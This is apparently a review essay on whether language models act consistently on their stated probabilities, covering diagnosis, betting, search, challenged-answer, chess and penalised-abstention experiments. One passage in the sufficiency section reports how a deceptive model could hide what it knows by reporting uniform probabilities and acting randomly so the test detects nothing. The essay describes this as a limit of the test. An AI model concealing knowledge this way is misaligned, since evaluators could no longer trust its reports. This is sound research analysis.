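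Yamin and colleagues adapt this kind of experiment to language models. They give a model a description of a patient and ask for the probability that the patient has a condition. In a separate conversation, they give it the same description and ask for a diagnosis. Because the model has no record of its first answer, being asked for a probability cannot influence its decision the way it sometimes does with people. The researchers also know whether the patient actually had the condition, but they never tell the model. Each case therefore provides a stated probability, an action and an outcome.

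They then look for patterns in the actions that would be impossible for a rational agent that sincerely held the stated probabilities. To do this, they take the stated credence as given and check whether any utility function could explain the actions. The usual method assumes a utility function and calculates the credence from the actions.

Strict maximisation of expected utility would be too severe a standard, because a single slip would refute it. Yamin and colleagues allow for inconsistency by using a perturbed utility maximiser. Such an agent picks a probability for each available action so as to maximise

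(expected utility, averaged over the actions) − C,

where C is a cost that depends only on the probabilities it picks. Without C, the agent would always take the best action. With it, the agent takes better actions more often and is close to random when two actions are about equally good. One common choice of C makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. If B = 7 and H = 3, an agent of this type will treat 50% of the patients it thinks are 30% likely to be ill, 73% of those at 40%, and 95% of those at 60%.

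The researchers do not need to know C or the utility. The agent may even weight probabilities unevenly, as people do when they treat small risks as larger than they are, as long as it does so in the same way for every patient. But the description of the patient must affect the action only through the agent's belief. Two testable conditions follow: sufficiency and monotonicity.

### Sufficiency

If the stated probability is the belief the agent acts on, then among patients with the same stated probability of illness, those it treats should be no more likely to be ill than those it doesn't. This condition, called sufficiency, means that an observer who knows the stated probability should learn nothing more from the action about whether the patient is ill.

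Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients. It treats half of them.

| | Ill | Not ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Not treated | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| All patients | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, since the model said 30% and 30 patients were ill. Treating half of the patients is consistent with a credence of 30%, because with B = 7 and H = 3 an agent with that credence would be indifferent between treating and not treating. But choosing at random would have put about 15 ill patients in each group, whereas the model's choices produced one group in which 40% were ill and another in which 20% were. The model was never told who was ill, so it must have responded to something in the descriptions that distinguishes the groups but isn't reflected in its reports.

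Treating the first group and leaving the second gains 20 × 7 − 30 × 3 = 50 points, while tossing a coin would gain nothing on average. An observer with only the reports could not earn those 50 points, which measure the value of what the reports omit.

Adjusting the reported numbers cannot fix this, because a recalibration rule that changed 30% to 25% or 35% would make the same change for all 100 patients and still not separate them. Good calibration therefore does not imply sufficiency.

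A finding like this needs a lot of data, because with only 100 patients a split as uneven as 20 and 10 would happen by chance about one time in twenty. Even a real failure of sufficiency doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. As the previous section described, models often use only a few round numbers, and a model that reports 30% for every credence between 20% and 40% would produce the same table.

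### Monotonicity

A model could satisfy sufficiency and still violate monotonicity, the requirement that its actions shift consistently in one direction as its stated probability rises. Suppose it treats 30% of the patients it gives a 20% chance of illness, 70% of those it gives 50%, and 40% of those it gives 80%. Whatever the model's utility, treatment should become either steadily more attractive or steadily less attractive as illness becomes more likely.

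With two actions, the researcher need only check that the share of patients treated never falls as the stated probability of illness rises. A third action, such as deferring the decision, makes the check harder because the share of patients deferred might rise and then fall as the probability increases. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a number equal to its value when the patient is ill minus its value when the patient is well. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1 point, a wrong one −1 and deferral 0. Then diagnosing illness has the number 2, deferring has 0 and diagnosing health has −2. The average of these numbers, weighted by how often the model takes each action, must never fall as the stated probability rises.

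The researchers don't know the model's values, so they search for any set of numbers under which the average rises at every step. They conclude that no utility could explain the actions only if no such set exists. This test is lenient. A model that diagnosed illness less often as its credence in illness rose would pass, because a utility that rewards wrong diagnoses would explain its behaviour.

### The limits of observing from outside

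Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that the data can test. If a model's actions satisfy both, there is a perturbed utility maximiser that believes the stated probabilities and produces the same joint pattern of probabilities, actions and outcomes. Monotonicity guarantees that some utility and cost C generate the right actions at each stated probability, and sufficiency guarantees that the agent needs no information beyond that probability. No analysis of these three quantities could therefore distinguish the real model from this agent. A researcher would need a different kind of evidence, such as other tasks, other prompts or the model's internal activations.

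A model that fails either condition cannot be a rational agent of this type that holds its stated beliefs, but a model that passes both may still not hold them. Yamin and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports random probabilities and takes random actions. It satisfies sufficiency because neither its reports nor its actions depend on the patients. Monotonicity does not rule it out either, because the share of patients it treats is about the same at every stated probability and so never reverses direction. Under the theorem, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an agent that believes every probability it reports but doesn't care what happens to the patients.

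A capable deceptive model could also pass the test. If the model in the table knew which patients were at 40% and which at 20%, it could hide this by reporting 30% for everyone and treating a random half of them. The treated and untreated groups would then have about the same share of ill patients, and the test would detect nothing. Using separate conversations would do little to prevent this, since the model could follow the same policy in each without remembering the other. The model would, however, lose the 50 points it could have earned by using its knowledge. The test therefore limits the use of concealed knowledge only in decisions that researchers observe.

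### The diagnosis experiments

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to four medical tasks. For structural heart disease they used records from over 100,000 patient encounters, and for diabetes they used a large US telephone health survey. The other two tasks, fever and colic in children, came from probability models that a paediatric specialist had built. A typical description might be of a male hospital inpatient aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram.

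The decision prompt asked whether the model could make a decision, and then which diagnosis it would choose if it had to. It did not state any payoffs. The researchers classified each pair of replies as diagnosing the condition, ruling it out or deferring. They tested GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times, which gave 1,000 observations for each of the 16 combinations of task and model setting. All three models predate the strongest models of late 2026.

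(The researchers released the first version of the study in February 2026 as *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*. The paper with that title at the ICLR 2026 conference is an early version of the same work, so the two count as one piece of evidence.)

Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations. The researchers estimated how much information the outcome carried about the model's action once they knew the model's stated probability. This quantity should be zero for a sincere perturbed maximiser, but its 95% confidence interval lay above zero every time. They then recalibrated the stated probabilities with isotonic regression, which replaces them with the best-fitting values that keep the same order. The estimates stayed above zero in all 16 combinations and rose in 15. One likely reason for the increase is that isotonic regression often gives different probabilities the same value, which discards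 some of their information.

To judge the size of the failures, the researchers trained one program to predict a model's action from its stated probability alone and another to predict it from both that probability and the true outcome. The table gives the percentage by which adding the true outcome reduced the prediction error in the first version of the study. The averages are simple means of the four tasks.

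| Model setting | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 2.8 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 22.8 | −2.4 | 6.5 |

In the revised version, the averages by model run from about 5% to 15%. As a rough comparison, knowing who was ill in the constructed example would reduce the error in predicting treatment by 3.5%. A 12% reduction would require the model to treat 24 of the 30 ill patients and only 26 of the 70 healthy ones. The larger gains in the table therefore represent considerable unreported information, while the smallest are negligible.

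Reasoning seems to help GPT-5, since the gain was smaller at the high reasoning setting on all four tasks. With more reasoning, the model may assess a patient the same way in both conversations. However, this is only one model, and the improvement on colic was slight.

### How much the failures prove

Which combinations look worst depends on how sufficiency is measured. Llama on the colic task had the highest information estimate, yet knowing the outcome improved the predictions by only 0.6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. For DeepSeek on diabetes, knowing the outcome made the predictions worse. The gain was clearly positive in 12 of the 16 combinations. Repeated observations may partly explain the discrepancy. Each set of 1,000 observations contains only 200 patients, and the five observations of the same patient share an outcome and often an action, which could make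 the link between outcome and action look stronger than it is.

Random variation in the reports is another concern. When the researchers repeated the same question about the same patient, the standard deviation of a model's answers averaged around 0.09 to 0.11. A model might easily report 30% on one occasion for a patient it usually gives 40%, or for one it usually gives 20%. If its decisions follow its usual view of each patient, the data will show the same stated probability for both patients but different actions. This is the pattern in the constructed example, and here it would arise even if the reports left nothing out systematically. Averaging several reports for each patient before running the test would reduce the problem. So would inferring the belief from many prompts, as Smolin and Wilder do.

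A third possibility is that the model treats the same error as more serious for some patients than for others. It might diagnose heart disease more readily in elderly patients, who are more often ill, because it treats a missed diagnosis as more serious for them. Its actions would then be related to whether patients are ill even if its reports left nothing out. The first version of the study checks for this by also giving both prediction programs the patient's description. The gains from adding the outcome were usually smaller but remained statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations, which Yamin and colleagues interpret as inconsistency that the context does not explain.

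That conclusion seems too strong. The model saw only the description, so if a program had fully learned how the description affects the model's decisions, adding the outcome would not improve its predictions. The outcome still improved them, probably because 200 patients were too few for the program to learn this. The check therefore does little to distinguish unreported beliefs from costs that vary between patients.

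Monotonicity held up better. In the first version, the researchers compared the actions in pairs. Between diagnosing the condition and ruling it out, they found a significant reversal in only one of the 16 combinations, Llama on diabetes. Reversals were more common when one of the two actions was deferral. They affected up to about 30% of the comparisons in some combinations, though GPT-5 at high reasoning had none on any task. Pairwise comparison requires the extra assumption that the option to defer does not change the relative odds of the other two actions. In the revised version, the researchers tested all three actions together. Strict monotonicity, in which every change in the mix of actions goes in the right direction, held in 9 of the 16 combinations, and there was a clear violation in one.

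So models were usually readier to diagnose when they stated a higher probability, although that probability did not fully explain the decision. Stated probabilities may therefore help predict what a model will do more than 16 failures out of 16 would suggest. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the deviations are mild for many tasks and models, and that reports can be a useful guide to behaviour if researchers first check them on the same task. The wide differences within each row of the table support checking each task, since a model that did well on one often did badly on another.

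### Changing the instructions and checking coherence

A rational agent's belief about a patient should not depend on how it will use the belief. To test whether models meet this standard, Yamin and colleagues asked for the same probabilities again, telling the model in one prompt that they would score its answers by squared error and in another by absolute error. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did when the original prompt was repeated. Llama's answers changed by a root mean square of 0.22, more than twice its normal variation. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning changed every model's answers more than the scoring rules did. Yamin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which over half of the human subjects failed a similar test.

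Absolute error, unlike squared error, does not reward honest reports. An agent that is 80% sure of a claim minimises its expected absolute error by reporting 100%, which gives an expected error of 0.2, compared with 0.32 for an honest report. If GPT-5 and DeepSeek had been trying to optimise the score, their answers should have moved towards 0 and 1 under the absolute-error prompt, but the small changes they made give little sign of this. The models may have been reporting a stable belief regardless of the incentive, or they may have ignored the scoring rule.

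The last test checks only whether a model's stated probabilities are coherent. As the previous section noted, a current probability should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after learning something new. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 30% chance of heart disease, and that the chance would be 60% if a certain heart signal were prolonged and 20% if not. It also gives the signal a 25% chance of being prolonged. These figures are coherent, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. If the model had instead given the signal a 50% chance of being prolonged, the figures would be incoherent, because the average would be 40%, a third higher than the stated 30%.

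Yamin and colleagues asked each model for all of these quantities and calculated the typical disagreement as a share of the original probability. For comparison, they trained a standard statistical predictor on the true probabilities and made the same calculation for it. The language models were usually much less coherent than this predictor, and none was consistently better than the rest. The models whose actions fitted their reports most closely were not reliably the most coherent. A coherence check is easier to run because it needs neither decisions nor outcomes, but it is a poor substitute for observing what a model does.

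## Bets, searches, challenged answers and game moves

The diagnosis prompts in the previous section stated no payoffs, so the researchers had to allow for any values the model might have. A bet states the payoffs in dollars, and the prompt can also tell the model how to value them. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) offered seven models bets on real future events and compared the bets with the probabilities the models gave when asked. Other experiments in the paper tested whether models search for information when they are unsure, and whether they keep their answers when a user objects.

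*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* first appeared in November 2025 under another title. The first version has an experiment on Bayesian updating, and the search experiment came later. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, a NeurIPS 2025 abstract, describes the experiment on user objections. All three titles belong to one study, so they count as one piece of evidence. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. All date from 2024 or 2025, and later experiments suggest that newer models are more consistent.

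### A bet on a fair coin

Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could work out a good bet when the probability was obvious. The prompt gave a model $100 and described a market on the toss of a fair coin. A 25-cent ticket that pays $1 on heads would return 50 cents on average, or $2 for each dollar staked.

A bettor with linear utility cares only about her average winnings, so she should stake all $100. She will have $400 half the time and nothing the other half. A bettor with logarithmic utility values every doubling of her money equally, which makes losing everything infinitely bad. Her best stake is the fraction of her money given by the Kelly criterion,

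(p − m) / (1 − m),

where p is her probability for the side she backs and m is its price. Here that is (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75, or one third. If she stakes $33.33, she ends with $200 or $66.67.

Each model faced this problem with heads at 25 cents and at 75 cents, under both kinds of utility. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models placed the best bet all four times. GPT-4o mini and Mistral did so with linear utility but were $8 to $21 away from it with logarithmic utility. Llama chose the right side every time but was $33 to $50 away from the best bet. Only Gemma chose the wrong side, which it did twice, once betting its whole $100.

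So at least for the stronger models, poor bets on real questions can't be due to an inability to do the arithmetic. (The instructions even contained an error. For a bettor who thinks Yes is 15% likely when the market price implies 25%, they gave the Kelly bet as $13.30 on No, but the formula gives $40.) The coin is an easy case, though, because everyone knows its probability and the price is far from it.

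### Bets on real questions

The real questions came from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The researchers chose 366 questions that opened after 1 January 2025 and had at least 100 forecasters. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They obtained each model's probability from its verbal confidence and from its token probabilities, then asked the model to bet part of $100 on the same question, with the crowd's probability as the price.

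The first of two scores for the bets is the distance in dollars between the model's bet and the best bet given its earlier probability. If the best bet is $25 on No and the model bets $20 on Yes, the distance is $45, whereas not betting would give a distance of $25. With logarithmic utility, most models were further from the best bet, on average, than if they had never bet, and further than if they had bet as though every event had a 50% chance.

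The second score depends only on which side the model bets on, not on the size of the bet. A bet is consistent if it is on the side that the model's belief makes good value at the market price, which may not be the side the model thinks is likelier to win. Suppose a model thinks Yes is 60% likely and the market price of Yes is 80 cents. No costs 20 cents and is worth 40 cents by the model's estimate, so the model should back No, and the study's definition would count that bet as consistent. Pal and colleagues sometimes describe a failure on this score as betting against the side the model believes in, which is easy to misread as betting against the likelier outcome.

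Even by this definition, no model chose the favourable side more than 79% of the time in any setting. The GPT models often chose it less than half the time, which is worse than random betting, which would choose it about 50% of the time. Nyarko and Schotter found a rate of 76% for students choosing between two moves, so the best model result isn't obviously worse than human behaviour, but the GPT results are clearly worse.

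### The price as evidence

A fair objection to this comparison is that the models gave their probabilities without seeing the market price, which is evidence about the event. A forecaster who put the chance at 60% should probably reconsider after learning that a hundred other people put it at 80%.

Language models have particularly good reason to rely on market prices. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares their forecasts with prices on Manifold, a prediction market, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Even against the market price at its own training cutoff, every model scored between 1.61 and 2.64 times worse than the market. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the crowd estimate as the most powerful single input for questions of this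 kind. Models do seem to use it. When the prompts in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) included market data, most models' forecasts stayed close to the market's, although some models tended to avoid probabilities as extreme as the market's.

A model that moves its belief towards the market price should bet less but stay on the same side. If it gives weight λ to its own belief p and the rest to the price m, its new belief is λp + (1 − λ)m. This differs from the price by λ(p − m), which is smaller than the original gap but has the same sign. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that the bet that maximises expected log wealth is then exactly λ times its original size. The table applies this to a model that starts at 60% for Yes and sees a price of 80 cents.

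| Weight on its own belief | New belief in Yes | Best bet, logarithmic utility | Best bet, linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $25 on No | $100 on No |
| 1/2 | 70% | $12.50 on No | $100 on No |
| 1/4 | 75% | $6.25 on No | $100 on No |
| 0 | 80% | Nothing | Indifferent |

Partial deference to the market can explain some of the distance from the best logarithmic bet, but not bets on the wrong side. Complete deference could explain some of those, because the prompt required the model to bet. A model that fully accepts the market price has no reason to prefer either side, and if it picks one at random, it will bet against its earlier belief about half the time.

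The model would have good reason to switch to Yes only if it ended up above 80%. This is possible if it treats the crowd's forecast as independent of what it already knew. Starting from even odds, one piece of evidence that alone supports 60% and a separate piece that alone supports 80% together support 86%, which makes the best logarithmic bet about $29 on Yes. But the forecasters also had access to much of what a language model knows about public events, so treating the two as independent would rarely be right.

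A model might also overshoot the price because it handles new evidence badly. The first version of the study gives some reason to suspect this. Pal and colleagues took 767 patient records and asked each model for the probability of diabetes from some of the measurements, then again after revealing the rest. They compared the second answer with the one implied by Bayes' rule and the model's own estimates. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points for Llama, the most consistent model, and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least consistent. For every model except GPT-4o, the new measurements made the predictions less accurate. If models react this erratically to new measurements, their probabilities may also move past a market price for no good reason.

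Pal and colleagues write that they told the models the market was fair, but in their sample prompt they call it inefficient and tell the model to form its own estimate before betting. The model may therefore be betting on a second estimate, made when it could see the price, while the researchers compare the bet with its first estimate.

### Why agreement could fall below half

Small random differences between two estimates can put them on opposite sides of the price. Suppose the second estimate differs from the first by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about as much as the models' answers varied in the diagnosis experiments. If the first estimate is 5 points from the price, the second will fall on the other side about 31% of the time. If the first is 20 points away, it will do so only about 2% of the time. The score for choosing a side counts these cases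 equally, even though a wrong bet loses little on average when belief and price nearly agree.

Random variation can only bring agreement down towards 50%, so it can't explain why the GPT models were often below that. Their choices were also fairly stable, since each model's choices of side under linear and logarithmic utility had a correlation of around 85–90%. Something other than the earlier probability seems to have systematically determined the bets.

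One possible explanation is that the models copied the example in the prompt. The sample prompt for a real question shows a single worked bet, in which the bettor's probability is ten points above the market's and she bets on Yes. A model that copied this pattern would back Yes on every question, and would usually bet against its stated beliefs if most of them were below the market price. Counting how often each model backed Yes, or reversing the example, would test this.

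The poor agreement could also come from the method of reading token probabilities. The prompt told the model to respond with "T" if it thought the event would happen and "F" if not. A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely should answer T every time. If a model does the same, its probability for T will be close to 100%, and at a price of 80 cents the researchers will conclude that it should back Yes, when a 60% belief favours No at that price. Verbal confidence avoids this problem because the prompt asked directly for a probability. Agreement was poor with that method too, so the T-or-F question can be only part of the explanation.

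### Searching when unsure

The search experiment resembles Ramsey's example of a walker who can cross a field to ask the way. Other things being equal, a model that can call a search tool before answering a question should search more often when it is less confident. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) summarises Pal and colleagues as finding that models' actions often contradict their separately elicited confidences, in tool use as well as in bets and challenged answers.

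What counts as a contradiction depends on the cost of searching. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and a wrong one lose L, and suppose a search costs c points and always finds the right answer. Searching is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × (1 + L) > c,

where p is the probability that the model's own answer is correct. With L = 1 and c = 0.2, the model should search whenever its confidence is below 90%. If searching is free, it should search every time unless it is certain, and a search rate that doesn't vary with confidence would be perfectly reasonable. A model that searches less often as its confidence falls is harder to defend. It would need some reason to expect that searches will fail on the questions it finds hardest, which may be true of very obscure facts.

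### Holding an answer when a user objects

In the third experiment, a user objected to a model's answer, for example by saying that it was incorrect, and the researchers recorded whether the model kept its answer. The four datasets covered predicting the output of short programs, factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and school mathematics (GSM-Symbolic).

How often a model should abandon its answer when challenged depends on how much it should trust the user, so no single rate is correct. The rate also varies with the wording of the challenge. Mistral kept 73% of its correct answers when the user asked whether it was sure, but 43% when the user said the answer was incorrect. Pal and colleagues therefore test only whether models keep an answer more often when they are more confident in it. They sort the answers into ten groups by confidence, find the share kept in each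 group, and calculate the rank correlation between confidence and that share. The score is +1 if the share rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step.

This score measures how consistently the share of answers a model keeps rises with its confidence, not how much it rises. A model that keeps 50% of its least confident answers and 59% of its most confident ones, rising by one point per group, scores +1, and so does a model that rises at every step from 5% to 95%. With ten groups, chance is an unlikely explanation only for scores above about +0.65 or below about −0.65.

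When confidence was measured by token probabilities, GPT-4o mini had the highest average score, 0.88, followed by GPT-4o at 0.84. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. For the three open models, the researchers also measured confidence by sampling 100 answers to each question. The table lists the sampling score first and the token-probability score second.

| Questions | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
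|---|---|---|---|
| Program output | 0.90 / −0.16 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| SimpleQA | 0.64 / −0.89 | 0.30 / 0.22 | 0.24 / 0.81 |
| GPQA | 0.02 / 0.22 | 0.12 / 1.00 | 0.76 / −0.47 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| Average | 0.59 / 0.04 | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.42 |

On SimpleQA, Llama appears to defend its confident answers or to abandon them depending on how the researchers measured its confidence, even though its behaviour is the same in both cases. Neither method always predicts behaviour better, since Gemma looks almost perfectly consistent on GPQA when confidence is measured by token probabilities and barely consistent when it is measured by sampling. A researcher who used only one method could have reached a firm but misleading conclusion about any of these models.

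A low score doesn't always mean that a model responded badly to the objection. Averaged over the four datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 61% of its correct answers and 27% of its incorrect ones, the largest difference of any model. GPT-4o mini kept 69% and 61%, the smallest difference, even though it had the highest consistency score. Gemini may have worked through the problem again after the objection and found its mistakes, in which case its decision depended on new reasoning rather than on its earlier confidence. That would make it less predictable from its reports, but arguably a better assistant. (It did not do this everywhere. On GPQA it kept slightly more of its incorrect answers than of its correct ones.)

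### Changing the prompt

Pal and colleagues tried three additions to the open models' instructions. The first was to stick to beliefs the model was confident in and be flexible about the rest. The second was to state its confidence as a percentage after answering, and the third was to give short answers without step-by-step reasoning.

When confidence was measured by sampling, all three instructions raised the average scores of Llama and Gemma. Llama rose from 0.59 to between 0.66 and 0.77, and Gemma from 0.58 to between 0.80 and 0.83. Only the request for a percentage helped Mistral, which rose from 0.69 to 0.82. When confidence was measured by token probabilities, Llama and Gemma hardly changed or got slightly worse, while Mistral improved under all three instructions.

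These gains probably did not come from models following the advice about confidence. Asking for short answers helped Gemma as much as telling it to act on its confidence did. Almost all of Gemma's gain also came from one dataset, GPQA, where its score rose from 0.12 to at least 0.93 under every instruction. The low starting score may have been partly due to chance, or any change to the instructions may have been enough to alter it.

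They also tried activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations to see how its behaviour changes. They made the vector by averaging the activations from cases where the model had kept its answer and subtracting the average from cases where it had given way, then added multiples of it while the model responded to the objection. On GPQA, with confidence taken from token probabilities, this raised Mistral's score from −0.47 to 0.46 and Llama's from 0.22 to 0.56. The researchers take this as a sign that the models represent something like confidence-guided revision. However, the vector captures the difference between keeping and changing an answer, which need not represent confidence.

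### Calibration as a predictor of consistency

The study found little evidence that better-calibrated models act more consistently with their stated confidence. The average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17, where 1 would mean that better-calibrated models were always more consistent. This gives developers little reason to test calibration on a benchmark and skip the harder test of behaviour.

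The first version reports the correlations separately. For betting distance they ranged from −0.46, with token probabilities and linear utility, to 0.25, with verbal confidence and linear utility. Pal and colleagues conclude from the negative figures that well-calibrated models tend to bet against their beliefs more often, but seven models are too few to establish this. A rank correlation across that many models has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no relationship or with a moderate one in either direction. The calibration figures for this experiment also came from 127 different questions that had already been resolved, because nobody yet knew the answers to the ones the models bet on. Accuracy was a somewhat better predictor, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.64 in three of the four betting comparisons and 0.11 in the fourth.

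Verbal confidence and sampling had almost the same average calibration error (0.127 and 0.117, as given earlier), but their average consistency scores were 0.361 and 0.614. So two measures can be about equally calibrated and still differ a good deal in how well they predict actions. This doesn't show that sampling is the better predictor, because the figures come from different tasks. The 0.614 is the average for the three open models when a user objected, and the researchers did not use verbal confidence in that experiment. A fairer comparison is between sampling and token probabilities for the same three models and the same decisions. Token probabilities averaged 0.41, so sampling did better overall, despite the exceptions in the table.

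### Poor measurement or unstable behaviour

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the inconsistency. The elicitation methods may fail to capture a model's confidence, or its behaviour may be too unstable for any measure of confidence to predict.

Llama's results on SimpleQA favour the first explanation, because a change of method reversed the finding. The bets also count against the second, at least in its simplest form, because models mostly chose the same side when the researchers changed the utility function. A model may still be consistent within one kind of prompt but not between kinds, giving one probability for a bare question and another for a market. If so, an operator could not predict the bet from the first probability alone, however carefully they measured that probability.

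Better measurement may not remove the problem either. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes experiments in which models had to form beliefs during a game and act on them. Some of the beliefs were read by probes, small programs trained to extract information from a model's activations, and a probe might miss whatever governs the action. But the paper reports the same gap between belief and action when the model had stated its belief in words. It also argues that a model has failed to turn belief into action if its choices don't make full use of an accurate estimate readily available inside it, whether or not some other internal signal controls the choice. This definition is reasonable for someone who wants good decisions, but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the model acted on what it believed. Wang and colleagues report a similar gap between belief and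 action in decisions about when to abstain.

### Captures in a game of hidden information

Most of the events the models bet on were still undecided, so the experiment could compare the bets with the models' beliefs but not with what happened. Joshi's August 2026 study uses a game in which the truth is always on record. The game is a chess variant in which each player may secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. The piece with that status is called the Regent, and capturing it wins the game. In each turn's reply, the model gave its move and a short list of squares where the opponent's Regent might be, with a probability for each. The opponent was a simple chess program that followed fixed rules.

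The main model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Joshi chose because it was cheap. In 80 games, it made 62 captures where its stated probability that the piece was the Regent was at least 50%. Only one of those pieces was the Regent, with 0 of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second. A well-calibrated model would be expected to be right at least 31 times.

Captures are an unusual sample. Taking the Regent ends the game, so each game can contain only one correct capture but any number of wrong ones, and a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the Regent. Both facts make a low success rate less surprising, but they don't justify the model's stated confidence, because a calibrated player would take them into account. Joshi also scored every square the model named on every turn, whether or not it captured anything there. From the point in the game when the Regent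 could have moved, the model's probabilities were less accurate than giving every opposing piece an equal chance.

The Regent's location was close to unpredictable against this opponent. None of the methods Joshi tried, including a program with full access to the internal state of the game, reliably did better than treating every possible location as equally likely. Failing to find the Regent was therefore not the model's mistake, but it should have said that it had little idea where the Regent was.

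Other models did better, but the samples were small. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 high-confidence captures and Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24. With a higher output limit, Gemini 3 Flash was right in 4 of 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 4 of 8, a sample too small to show that it was overconfident. Only the difference between the best and worst of these results is statistically clear.

The 1-in-62 figure measures how far the model's beliefs were from the truth. Joshi's introduction wrongly describes it as a mismatch between belief and action. In all 62 cases, the model captured a piece that it had said was probably the Regent, but Joshi selected the cases for that match, so they can't show whether the model's beliefs generally guided its moves.

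Joshi separately tested whether the model's moves followed its beliefs, using 91 captures made on turns when the model had named at least two possible squares for the Regent. The captured piece stood on one of the named squares in 24 cases, or 26.4%. The rate was 29.2% in a comparison that matched the captures for how exposed each piece was but removed any link with the model's beliefs. The model was therefore no more likely than chance to capture a piece on a square it had named.

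Some of this has innocent explanations. A model may capture an undefended queen simply because it is a queen, and the short list leaves out squares to which the model might give a small probability. In one game, the model gave 70% and 20% to two squares and nothing to a third, captured the piece on the third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be the Regent. A sharper test would include only turns when the model could have captured the piece it thought most likely to be the Regent, and measure how often it did. Joshi's account of the 24 matching captures is also inconsistent, because it says the model had named only one square in 17 of them, although the analysis was supposed to include only turns with two or more.

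In the chess study, the model's beliefs were badly wrong, and there is no sign that they guided its captures. The study therefore doesn't show a model acting consistently on faulty beliefs. The market-price objection can't explain the missing link between belief and action, because the model gave its probabilities and its move in the same reply, with no new information in between. But the analysis of captures covers only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which came last of fifteen models in a separate calibration benchmark that Joshi cites, and the results may not apply to stronger models.

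## Answering or abstaining when errors are penalised

Questions that a model may decline to answer are a cleaner test than bets or games because there is no market price to consider, the researcher knows the right answer, and the penalty for a mistake determines how confident the model should be before answering. If a model acts on its stated confidence, it should abstain more as the penalty rises, starting with the answers it is least sure of. Wang and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with an evaluation called RiskEval and found that models kept answering at much the same rate however large the penalty was.

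### How RiskEval works

In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it was a careful expert test-taker and explained the scoring. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a mistake lost λ points. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100, which moved the decision threshold, λ/(1 + λ), from 9% to 99%. They did not state the threshold, so the model had to infer it from the penalty.

The model gives its answer and its confidence in one reply, or abstains. It is shown the payoffs throughout, so new information cannot explain a mismatch between its stated confidence and its decision to answer or abstain. In the betting experiment it could, because the models were shown the market price only after giving their probabilities.

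The researchers used all the questions in GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and 128 each from Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K (school mathematics), keeping the same questions at every penalty. They tested ten models, all released in 2025 and many of them the smaller, cheaper versions in their families: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3n, Llama 4 Maverick, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, and DeepSeek V3.2 with and without reasoning.

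Suppose a model states 67% confidence, which was GPT-5-mini's average on Humanity's Last Exam, and answers when a mistake costs 10 points. By its own estimate it can expect

0.67 × 1 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63 points.

Answering at 67% confidence when the penalty is 10 has an expected score of −2.63. Abstaining would score 0, so the regret is 2.63. At a penalty of 100, the same decision has a regret of 32.33. Wang and colleagues divide regret by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty, so that large penalties do not outweigh small ones. This gives 0.24 and 0.32, which are also the distances from 67% to the confidence thresholds for answering, 91% and 99%. A model can also incur regret by abstaining. If it abstains at 95% confidence when the penalty is 10, its normalised regret is 0.04.

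They divide the points a model actually scores in the same way and call the result normalised utility. At a penalty of 10, a correct answer is worth 0.09 and a mistake −0.91. At high penalties, normalised utility is therefore close to minus the share of all questions that the model got wrong. A program that always abstained would score 0.

### Results as the penalty rose

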